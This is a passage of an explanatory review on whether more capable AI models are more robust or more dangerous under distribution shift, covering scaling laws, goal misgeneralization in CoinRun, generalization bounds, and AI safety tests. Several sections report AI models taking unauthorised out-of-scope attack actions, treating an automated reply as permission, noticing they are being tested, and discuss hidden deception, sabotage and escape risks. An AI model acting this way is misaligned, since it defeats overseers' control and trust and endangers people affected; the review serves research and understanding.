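The law allows large models to be robust but doesn't guarantee that they are. It sets only a minimum steepness, and a model of any size can be far steeper. It also applies only to models that fit the training data so closely that they have memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid this minimum by stopping training before that point. They leave open how a smooth fit to the training data relates to robustness on new data.

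The formula also supports the opposite position. If p stays the same, fitting noisy data more closely increases ε, which raises the minimum steepness. Adding data at the same quality of fit also raises it. The law therefore favours larger models, but a model of the same size may have to be more fragile to fit the data more closely.

In a discussion they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an earlier experiment on handwritten digits. In that experiment, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters for this task, if the 784 pixels of each image vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. These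 estimates depend heavily on the number of independent ways in which the images vary, which nobody knows precisely.

### Does a larger model tolerate a larger shift?

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) makes the most direct claim that capacity brings robustness to distribution shift. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. Each task in its theory is a linear rule with d weights, and the prompt contains N solved examples. The distribution of tasks may shift by a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. The model is a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text. The paper measures the model's capacity by m, the number of dimensions in each attention head.

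With R for ordinary risk and W for worst-case risk, their bound is

W ≤ R + C₁ × ρ × √(d/m) + C₂ × ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

The middle terms cover shifts in the average task and in the spread of tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows at least in proportion to √m, so four times the capacity allows at least twice the shift.

The bound does not fully support that conclusion. The term with ρ² does not contain m, so it keeps growing with the shift however large the model is. Zhang and colleagues set C₂ to ½. With 16 examples and a tolerable increase in risk of 1, that term alone reaches the limit when ρ is about 2.8. Beyond that point, the bound cannot guarantee safety even for an infinitely large model. The square-root rule can therefore hold only while the term with m dominates.

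A shrinking upper bound also does not show that risk shrinks. Suppose a small model and a large one both have a worst-case risk of 10%. A proof might correctly bound that risk at 40% for the small model and 20% for the large one.

A more basic problem is that the proof largely assumes the benefit of capacity it is meant to establish. Zhang and colleagues state that the fully trained model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while keeping its weights small. Their formula for the sensitivity of those predictions depends on the examples and the noise but not on m. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales with head size. Taken literally, the match with ridge regression implies that fully trained models of every size have the same worst-case risk.

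The synthetic test results fit the predicted rule well. Zhang and colleagues varied m from 4 to 1,024, using uneven inputs and heavy-tailed noise to depart from the theory's ideal conditions. On a logarithmic scale, the tolerable shift rose with m at a slope of 0.453, against a predicted 0.5. At that slope, quadrupling the capacity multiplies the tolerable shift by about 1.87 instead of 2. The test used linear regression tasks, so it cannot show that the rule holds for ordinary language models.

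To find out, Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave some of the examples in each prompt the wrong label and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. The main task was to classify texts as safe or unsafe. With four examples in the prompt, the results for three of the families included:

| Model family | Tolerable share of wrong labels, from smallest model to largest |
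|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) | 0.37, 0.40, 0.60, 0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT (0.11, 0.26, 0.59 and 1.3 billion) | 0.13, 0.27, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Pythia (1.4 and 6.9 billion) | 0.31, 0.22 |

In every family shown, the largest model did worse than a smaller one. With eight examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's figure fell to 0.47, below the 1.5-billion model's 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the 3-billion model having more layers, but the Cerebras model with 24 layers did worse than the one with 12.

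Across all 21 models, tolerance correlated closely with accuracy on correctly labelled prompts (0.90). Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because a model that starts near 70% can lose little accuracy before it crosses the threshold. The models that could not do the task at all had almost no tolerance, whatever their size.

Wrong labels are also a poor substitute for the distribution shift in the theory, and Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment only as a qualitative stress test. A model that still answers correctly when 60% of its examples are wrong is probably relying on what it had already learned about the task rather than on the examples. That is useful, but it is not the kind of learning the theorem describes. The figures above 0.5 are also hard to interpret, because 0.5 is the largest share of flipped labels reported in the paper.

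Specialisation further complicates the claim in the title. Zhang and colleagues say that a model more specialised to its pretraining distribution may be more fragile when that distribution shifts. In a separate simulation, models trained on a narrow range of tasks tolerated less shift than models with broader training. But the mathematics behind these two statements conflicts. Narrow training gives a model a strong prior, meaning that it trusts its expectations more than the examples. In the theory, this protects against shift, but in the simulation it caused the failure. Either way, the paper doesn't support the idea that better performance on the pretraining distribution brings robustness by itself.

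### Robust agents must know about causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to adapt to distribution shift. They measure success by regret, or how much worse an agent's decisions do on average than the best possible decisions under the same conditions. The shifts they study are interventions that set, move or add noise to a variable in the environment, and they assume the agent is told which shift has occurred.

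"Robust agents learn causal world models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent has zero regret under every shift caused by local interventions on the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of those shifts, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal structure from the agent's decisions. The reconstruction covers all the variables that affect the agent's success, including hidden ones. If the agent has a small amount of regret, the observer gets an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for almost all environments, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

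The proof works by finding the point at which an agent switches its prediction. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a patient will recover, and an observer wants to know the chance of recovery with a certain drug. The observer asks for a prediction when something prevents recovery with probability q and the patient otherwise gets the drug. As q rises, the overall chance of recovery falls, and an optimal agent switches from "recovers" to "doesn't recover" when that chance reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.625 times the chance of recovery with the drug is 0.5, so the chance of recovery with the drug is 80%. Repeating this for enough questions of the same kind reveals the whole causal model.

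Good performance on the training distribution requires much less. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease, and 90% of those with the disease have a fever, compared with 10% of those without it. A model that predicts the disease from the fever is right 90% of the time, whichever one causes the other. Now every patient takes a drug that removes the fever. Half of the patients are still ill if the disease causes the fever, but only 10% are if the fever causes the disease. A test set collected before the drug was given cannot show which prediction is right, and neither could perfect knowledge of the training distribution.

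The theorem therefore links robustness to one kind of capability, knowledge of causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts, and that small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. Learning more about causes can therefore improve robustness. Higher test accuracy may come from a better causal model, but it may also come from a shortcut like the scanner mark, in which case the theorem gives no reason to expect robustness.

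Low regret also doesn't guarantee low worst-case risk. If the disease causes the fever and every patient has taken the drug, a model that sees only temperatures can be at most 50% accurate. An agent that reaches 50% has zero regret but is still wrong half the time. Causal knowledge helps an agent avoid preventable mistakes, but some shifts remove information that no agent can recover.

The theorem assumes an agent that can handle every possible intervention on every relevant variable, but few real agents even face all of these interventions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. Their proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment, such as prediction. This excludes a robot that moves objects or a trader who moves prices. *A Unifying Perspective on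 Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to tasks in which the agent's decision does change the environment.

Collecting more data does not always supply the missing knowledge. Enough varied data would remove the conflict in the example from Raghunathan and colleagues, but in the fever example, data from a million more patients at the same hospital would leave both causal explanations equally plausible. The developer would need data from patients in whom something had changed the fever, or a reason from outside the data to prefer one explanation.

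## The case that capable systems fail less often but more harmfully

More capable systems can fail less often and still be more dangerous, because each failure does more damage. A navigation program that errs once in a hundred trips does little harm if it only suggests routes, but it could do serious harm if it steered a ship.

### Capability-Risk Scaling

Yao formalizes this argument as Capability-Risk Scaling, where C is a system's capability and D(C) is the damage it could do. Under the rule for industrial accidents, the probability of catastrophe that society will accept is proportional to D(C)^(−α), so it shrinks as C and D(C) rise.

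Yao also defines an alignment error, ε, which can be the share of inputs on which the system does something unsafe. A higher ε never makes a catastrophe less likely, so ε must fall to keep the probability of catastrophe below a shrinking limit. As C grows without bound, the required ε tends to zero.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people. A new control system is ten times as reliable as the old one, but it controls so much more machinery that an accident would kill 10,000 people.

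| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one accident | 10 | 10,000 |
| Actual chance of an accident per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Accepted chance per year if α = 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accepted chance per year if α = 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The old system was well within the regulator's limit. The new one fails a tenth as often but is expected to cause 100 times as many deaths. It exceeds the limit by a factor of 10 if α = 1 and by a factor of 10,000 if α = 2.

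Yao's theorem covers only the last two rows, which show what society would demand. The actual chance of an accident is an assumption in this case. If the new system had an accident once in 10 billion years, it would meet both limits, and its expected deaths would be a thousandth of the old system's. Expected harm rises only if damage grows faster than the probability of failure falls, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

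The result also depends on two conditions. Damage must grow without limit, as Yao's proof sketch assumes, because otherwise the accepted probability could level off above zero. Every error rate above zero must also bring some chance of catastrophe. An independent safeguard, such as a valve that closes regardless of what the software does, could remove that chance and make a small error rate acceptable. Neither condition matters much in practice if the accepted probability is already too small for anyone to achieve.

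Yao expects society to demand an error rate of one in a billion or lower for high-impact systems. At that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions per second would make an error about every 11.6 days. Yao counts each of these errors as a catastrophe. If that is right, one in a billion would be far too lax. But if only one error in a million were catastrophic, the same system would cause a catastrophe about once in 32,000 years. The tolerable error rate therefore depends heavily on what fraction of errors are catastrophic, which Yao does not account for.

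Another of Yao's claims does concern actual safety. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters raises some score fastest. Yao states as a theorem that in highly capable models the gradients for capability and safety generally oppose each other, so training for capability makes a model less safe. Yao supports this with a two-sentence proof sketch, arguing that capability comes from smoothing over the data to learn broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp exceptions that smoothing erodes. The paper's appendix lists full proofs of several other theorems, but not of this one.

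The sketch also fits poorly with Yao's own assumption that more capable systems can represent more arbitrary rules, because such systems should learn sharp exceptions more easily. The opposition between the gradients is therefore a conjecture, and it may well hold for some training methods but not others.

Yao gives a more persuasive informal argument. A highly capable system is good at finding ways to reach its objective. If that objective differs from what people want, the system will tend to find the rare situations where the difference matters, which a weaker system might never find. The argument applies only to a system that stays competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong objective there.

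### When competence survives a shift but the goal does not

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced such systems on a small scale in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. After a distribution shift, the agent may fail to do anything sensible, which they call a capability generalization failure. It may also still act competently but pursue something other than the reward its developers chose, which they call goal misgeneralization.

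Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Software generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it at a random place the agent could reach.

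The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor the intended goal. Going right was a shortcut feature, like the scanner mark, but here it determined what the agent tried to do.

To check what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the wall was not its goal. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates the future reward from each situation and guides the agent's training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The same training process had therefore produced different goals in the agent and the critic, both of them wrong.

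An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so its score can hide the fact that it isn't seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was seeking the coin and sometimes failing.

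Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent was trained to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

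They also propose a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent was seeking some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. If the reward is low but the first explanation makes the path more probable, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. On a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% of goal-seeking for an agent that headed for the goal's old location, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation is impractical in complex environments, where nobody can list every possible goal.

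Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a competent agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent causes only accidents. They also list robust capabilities among the conditions for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that had only memorised its training levels would not act competently in new ones. But the experiments do not compare weaker agents with stronger ones, so they cannot show that a wrong goal becomes more likely as capability rises. The worst outcome in CoinRun was a missed coin, so the case for catastrophic harm depends on an argument about what more powerful agents could do. That argument would be weaker if capable systems tended to fail incoherently, without pursuing any goal.

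In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. However, the researchers knew which feature to vary. A developer who hadn't noticed that the coin was always on the right would have had no reason to move it, and wouldn't have seen the failure in test levels with the coin in its usual place.

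### Why misalignment risk may rise with capability

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives three reasons why misalignment (a difference between a system's goals and its developers') becomes riskier as capability rises. One is the growing autonomy and scale of use already described, and the other two concern the systems themselves.

According to a Redwood Research post, more capable systems may be more likely to become badly misaligned without anyone noticing, meaning that they deliberately deceive their developers and work against them. Such deception is easier for a system that can do complex reasoning where people cannot read it. The post's author expects that ability to grow with general capability, though the link is not certain. The author also expects future gains to come increasingly from training on long tasks and from designs in which the model passes information to itself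 in a form other than readable text, and thinks both make misalignment more likely.

More capable systems would also be better at causing harm once misaligned. They could subtly sabotage computer security or safety research while doing the work their developers intended. They would also have a better chance of escaping control. Taking power after an escape would require still more ability, because the system would have to outcompete people.

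Greater autonomy and a greater ability to cause harm make each failure more damaging, even if failures stay rare. A higher chance of hidden misalignment makes one especially bad kind of failure more common, even if the overall error rate falls. For example, newer models could give fewer wrong answers but be more likely to deceive the people who check their work.

The author roughly guesses how the total risk grows with capability, assuming that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. Systems that triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold, and to 25% for systems just able to do all of it. The author calls these numbers very uncertain, and no measurement supports them. Most of the estimated risk arrives late, with the most capable systems.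 The author thinks severe misalignment will probably become plausible well before systems have the abilities and freedom to make the overall risk large.

### Do goals or capabilities generalize further?

CoinRun is a small instance of a wider claim by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that advanced AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. Poor skills cause failures that a system can learn from. A bridge designed with bad physics falls down in any country, so a system that learns to reason well in one field can use that skill in others. Nothing similar corrects a wrong goal. A system with the wrong goal can have accurate beliefs and make excellent plans, and its success will not push it towards what its developers wanted.

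Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, many people can enjoy a good meal but can't cook one. A system should therefore need less data to learn what people value than to learn how to achieve it. Language models also train on a lot of writing about human values before they learn to carry out tasks. If Millidge is right, a system's skills would usually fail in an unfamiliar situation before its grasp of what people want did, so its failures would tend to be clumsy.

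Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, makes the narrower argument that a system needs skill to pursue a harmful plan intelligently in a strange situation, though it needs none to act at random. It must be able to predict events and choose between actions. A strange input cannot create these abilities, and the system has them only because training exercised them. Developers therefore have a chance to examine the abilities on familiar inputs, and to correct them, before a shift causes the system to use them harmfully.

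The CoinRun agent fits Christiano's description, since it had practised running to the right in every training level. But practice did not correct its goal, because running right always earned the full reward. The fault appeared only when researchers moved the coin. Developers can use Christiano's point to decide where to look for dangerous failures, but ordinary training won't necessarily remove them.

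CoinRun is weaker evidence against Millidge because its agents learned only from pixels and rewards and knew nothing about what people wanted. A language model starts with far more of that knowledge. It is harder to tell whether the model will act on it, because a system can correctly predict that its developers would object to an action and still take it.

### Ability and inclination in a simulated test

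In simulated security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates don't show how much of the difference came from what each model could do and how much from what it was inclined to do.

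*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (AISI, 2026) reports the share of runs that reached each stage of an attack. A run might stop early because the model chose not to continue or was unable to. Some runs used up their budget during the early stages, so longer tests might have produced higher rates at the later stages.

The rate of completed attacks is the share of runs in which a model tries to attack, multiplied by its success rate when it tries. Suppose Astra tried in 36.5% of runs and succeeded in 80% of those, while Sol tried in 42% and succeeded in 15%. These invented figures give completed-attack rates of exactly 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, even though Sol would be more inclined to attack. To separate inclination from ability, testers could authorise each model to attack the same targets, measure how often it succeeds, and compare that with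 what it does when the targets are off limits.

A later test measured ability more directly, because AISI asked models to attack a well-defended simulated company network and take control of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The task differed from the one in September, but such a large gap makes it likely that ability explains part of the earlier result.

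Other evidence suggests that inclination mattered too. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* says that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless. Astra also often asked for permission, which Sol never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. This suggests that Astra had some regard for its limits, but not much.

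A follow-up published in November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), examined the reasons models gave for not completing an attack. Some reasons were that the attack would be out of scope or harmful, and others were practical barriers. This is a step towards separating inclination from ability, but many runs mixed the two kinds of reason, and the researchers call the results only indicative. Most of the tested models sometimes took unauthorised actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

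OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings could be right, because a model might misbehave less often in ordinary work and still complete more attacks in security tests, which is the pattern this position predicts. But OpenAI was assessing its own product on different tasks, so the two sets of results do not establish that pattern.

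Both sets also depend on models behaving in tests as they would in use. AISI ran its September tests with Astra's cyber safeguards switched off, and it considers the main limitation of the results to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. This problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. If a model can tell a test from real use, moving from one to the other is itself a distribution shift, and a good test result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

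## What PAC-Bayes and mutual information bounds imply under distribution shift

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Two families, PAC-Bayes bounds and mutual information bounds, become looser as the learner takes in more information from its training data. These bounds don't imply that capability increases risk under distribution shift, even though a capable model has presumably learned a lot. The reason they don't also shows what kind of shift can make accuracy and robustness conflict.

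### The two bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a PAC-Bayes bound describes learning as a change of belief. Before training, the developer spreads probability over all the models that training might produce. This distribution is the prior. Training turns it into a posterior, which favours models that fit the data, and the system makes each prediction with a model drawn at random from the posterior. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

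true risk ≤ training risk + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The true risk, or ordinary risk, is the posterior's average loss on new data from the training distribution. The training risk is its average loss on the n training examples. KL is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, in nats, and measures how much the data changed the learner's distribution over hypotheses. δ is the chance of a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

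With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is only about 8.3, so KL dominates. The added term is about 0.16 when KL is 500 and about 0.32 when KL is 2,000.

The formula is easiest to understand when training can produce only K different models. If the prior gives each model the same probability and the posterior puts all its probability on one, KL is ln K. For any single model chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is more than t below its true error is at most exp(−2nt²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the K models is therefore at most K exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)], which is nearly the original formula. A KL of 500 corresponds to picking one model out of about 10²¹⁷. Identifying that model takes about 721 bits, so KL measures the length of a model's description in a code fixed before training.

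The mutual information bound is due to Xu and Raginsky. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, derive it from the same inequality as the PAC-Bayes bound. Write S for the training data, W for the learned model and I(S; W) for the mutual information between them. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

average of (true risk − training risk) ≤ √[I(S; W) / (2n)]

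With 10,000 examples, 500 nats of mutual information again give a bound of about 0.16, and 2,000 nats give about 0.32. The figures match because mutual information is the average KL under the best possible prior. As Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization Bounds*, a mutual information bound of this kind applies to the average over all the training sets a developer might have drawn, while a PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the training set the developer has.

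### Why a looser bound does not mean a higher risk

Banerjee and Montúfar summarise the idea behind PAC-Bayes and mutual information bounds as "The lesser the information revealed, the better the generalization." This might seem to imply that a more capable model is at greater risk under distribution shift, because it has absorbed more information from its training data and so has a looser bound.

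However, both bounds are upper limits, so a looser bound does not mean a higher risk. The same is true of the bound in *Bigger Is Safer*. Proving a conflict would require a lower bound on worst-case risk, which a few recent papers claim to prove.

Absorbing more information need not even loosen the overall limit, because it usually lowers training error as well. Here are three invented models, each trained on 10,000 examples with two possible answers:

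| KL | Training error | Added term | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 points | 52% |
| 500 | 20% | 16 points | 36% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 32 points | 33% |

The model that absorbed the most information has the lowest limit. A model that absorbed no information has almost no gap between training and true error only because it guesses.

### The information term is not about shift

Both bounds assume that new data comes from the training distribution. The information term accounts for overfitting to the training sample, but not for changes in the distribution after training.

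The simplest way to allow for a change is to add the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the resulting bound, where P is the training distribution and Q the new one:

error on Q ≤ error on P + total variation distance between P and Q

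The distance depends only on P and Q, so the bound adds the same amount for the shift whether a model's KL is 2,000 or 500. More data doesn't reduce that amount. With a million examples instead of 10,000, the information term for a KL of 2,000 falls from 0.32 to about 0.03, but a total variation distance of 0.2 still adds 0.2.

Pinsker's inequality limits how much a distribution shift can raise a model's error, given the KL divergence between the data distributions before and after the shift. The total variation between them is at most √(KL/2), so a shift of 0.08 nats can raise any model's error by at most 20 percentage points. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the inequality to convert KL divergence into total variation. The KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound does not limit the damage from a shift, because it compares beliefs about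 models before and after training.

More detailed bounds do take the type of model into account. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes the usual form as a sum of three terms: the error on the training distribution, a distance between the two input distributions, and a term that nobody can estimate without labelled data from the new distribution. In the best-known version, the distance depends on how much the rate of disagreement between two models in the permitted class can change from one distribution to the other. A more flexible class contains more pairs of models, so this distance can only grow. The third term depends on how well the best single model in the class could do on both distributions, so adding models can reduce it but not increase it. Greater flexibility can therefore loosen or tighten the bound. Both terms are the same for every model in the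 class, so they cannot show that the most accurate model is the most fragile.

Another approach multiplies the training error instead of adding to it. If a shift makes no case more than three times as common as it was in training, a model's error can at most triple, so 10% becomes at most 30% and 5% at most 15%. The more accurate model therefore has a lower cap on both its error and its robustness gap. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of ratio between new and training frequencies to bound error on the new distribution. The bound combines a measure of error on the training distribution with how often models drawn from the posterior disagree on the new inputs. A developer can measure that disagreement without labels.

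Ratios of this kind cannot handle inputs that never occurred in training. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that the multiplicative bound needs a separate term for the worst possible error on those inputs, and that estimating this term requires labels from the new distribution. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) finds a related fault in a standard additive bound, in which one term can take any value because the training distribution does not determine the correct labels for those inputs.

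### If the shift can go anywhere, the more accurate model wins

Suppose U contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.2 from P. "The model makes a mistake" is an event like any other, so its probability can rise by at most 0.2. An opponent can reach that limit by taking 0.2 of the probability away from cases the model gets right and giving it to cases the model gets wrong. For a model with 10% error, the share of correctly answered cases falls from 90% to 70% and the share of mistakes rises from 10% to 30%. With R for ordinary error, worst-case error is therefore

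W = R + 0.2, up to a maximum of 1

A model with 10% ordinary error has a worst-case error of 30%, and one with 5% has 25%, so both have a robustness gap of 20 points. The more accurate model has the lower worst-case error unless both reach 100%. If the shift can only change how often existing cases occur, a model with no errors has a worst-case error of zero, because there are no mistakes to make more common.

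This agrees with Hu and colleagues' theorem that models rank in the same order by ordinary error as by worst-case error. The theorem covers sets defined by any f-divergence, a measure that averages a convex function f of the ratio between two distributions. Total variation is an f-divergence with f(x) = |x − 1|/2 (*Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, 2023).

The theorem holds for the whole family because the 0-1 loss counts all mistakes equally. The hardest distribution multiplies the probability of every mistake by one factor and the probability of every correct answer by another. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the model's ordinary error and the size of the set, not on which cases the model gets wrong. With KL divergence, the robustness gap is no longer the same for every model, but the ranking of the models doesn't change.

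Hu and colleagues considered this a defect of the method, because a developer who trains against such a set to protect the model from shift ends up aiming for the classifier that is best on the training distribution. It also means that accuracy and robustness cannot conflict when the opponent can freely reweight individual cases. A conflict requires a more structured set, such as one where the opponent shifts whole groups of cases together or makes small changes to each input. The opponent then cannot target every model's mistakes equally well, so worst-case risk depends on which mistakes a model makes.

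### Shifts between groups

Suppose a task has two equally common groups of cases. Model A has a 10% error rate on both. Model B has a 2% error rate on one and 14% on the other, for a lower average of 8%. If the mixture of groups can change freely, B's worst-case error is 14%, compared with 10% for A, even though B is more accurate on the original mixture.

For smaller changes in the mixture, Hu and colleagues derive a formula:

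W = R + √r × (standard deviation of the groups' errors)

Here r is the largest permitted shift, measured by Pearson divergence, another f-divergence. With r = 0.5, A's worst-case error is still 10%, because its two groups have the same error. B's is 8% + 0.71 × 6%, or about 12.2%. Lower average error reduces worst-case error only if the difference in error between groups doesn't increase too much.

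Hu and colleagues also found the conflict in real data. They trained linear classifiers in the standard way and then trained others to minimise the worst-case error when the proportions of the classes change, within a KL divergence of 0.5. The results included:

| Dataset | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, robust training | Worst-case error, standard training | Worst-case error, robust training |
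|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Phishing | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 39.6% |

On Adult and Letter, robust training lowered worst-case error substantially but reduced ordinary accuracy by a few points. On Phishing it did not reduce ordinary accuracy, and on Satimage it made the classifier less accurate without making it more robust. Ordinary error rose on seven of the eight datasets in this comparison. Training against every distribution within the same KL divergence instead gave an ordinary error of 15.4% and a worst-case error of 30.4% on Adult, almost exactly the same as standard training. All of these classifiers were linear, so a more flexible model might have improved on both measures.

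Someone still has to decide which groups matter. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* trains a model without group labels. An opponent looks for groups on which the model does badly, but may use only groups that a simple feature can pick out, such as the background or brightness of an image. Without this restriction, it could assemble a group of mislabelled photographs with nothing else in common. The simplicity requirement is also a limit on KL divergence from a prior, but it restricts the opponent rather than the learner. On datasets with group labels, the method performed as well as one that used them.

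### A PAC-Bayes bound for the worst groups

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, extend PAC-Bayes to the groups on which a model does worst. The developer chooses reference shares for the groups, and an opponent may multiply any share by up to 1/α. With k groups, m examples in a given group and a model drawn from the posterior, the bound is

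worst-group true risk ≤ worst-group training risk + √[average over groups of (D + ln(2k√m/δ)) / (2αm)]

D replaces KL. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the drawn model's probability under the posterior to its probability under the prior, or zero if that ratio is below one.

With two groups of equal reference share and α = ½, the opponent can put all the weight on one group. If each group has 5,000 examples and D is 500, the added term is about 0.32, twice the 0.16 of the ordinary bound. If one group has 9,900 examples and the other has 100, the term rises to about 1.6, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1. If D were 20, the term would be about 0.37 even for the unequal groups.

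Information therefore weakens this guarantee much more when one group is small. This is the closest the bounds come to supporting the tempting inference, but the cause is still small-sample uncertainty, which more examples from that group would reduce. The bound can also be far above the true error. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of a waterbird on land. If the four groups had equal reference shares and the opponent could choose any one of them, that small count alone would make the added term at least 0.25, even with D = 0. Yet one network that Sagawa and colleagues trained misclassified only 15.4% of its worst group.

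### Shifts that move the inputs

Distances that take account of how far inputs move, such as the Wasserstein distance, can also treat models differently. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study excess loss, which is how much worse a trained model does after a shift than the best possible model would. For standard training they prove that

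excess loss ≤ L × Wasserstein distance + a remainder

The constant L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change, and the remainder includes error from limited data. In one example, excess loss grows in proportion to the distance, so no better general formula exists for standard training.

Robust satisficing replaces L with a smaller factor, but adds a penalty that grows as the developer demands less sensitivity. Suppose the shift has a distance of 0.1 and the method lowers the factor from 3 to 1. The shift term falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the bound improves if the penalty is below 0.2. If no shift occurs, the penalty raises the bound with no benefit. This trade-off between sensitivity and ordinary performance depends on how steeply the loss changes, not on how much information the model has absorbed.

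### Information absorbed is a poor measure of capability

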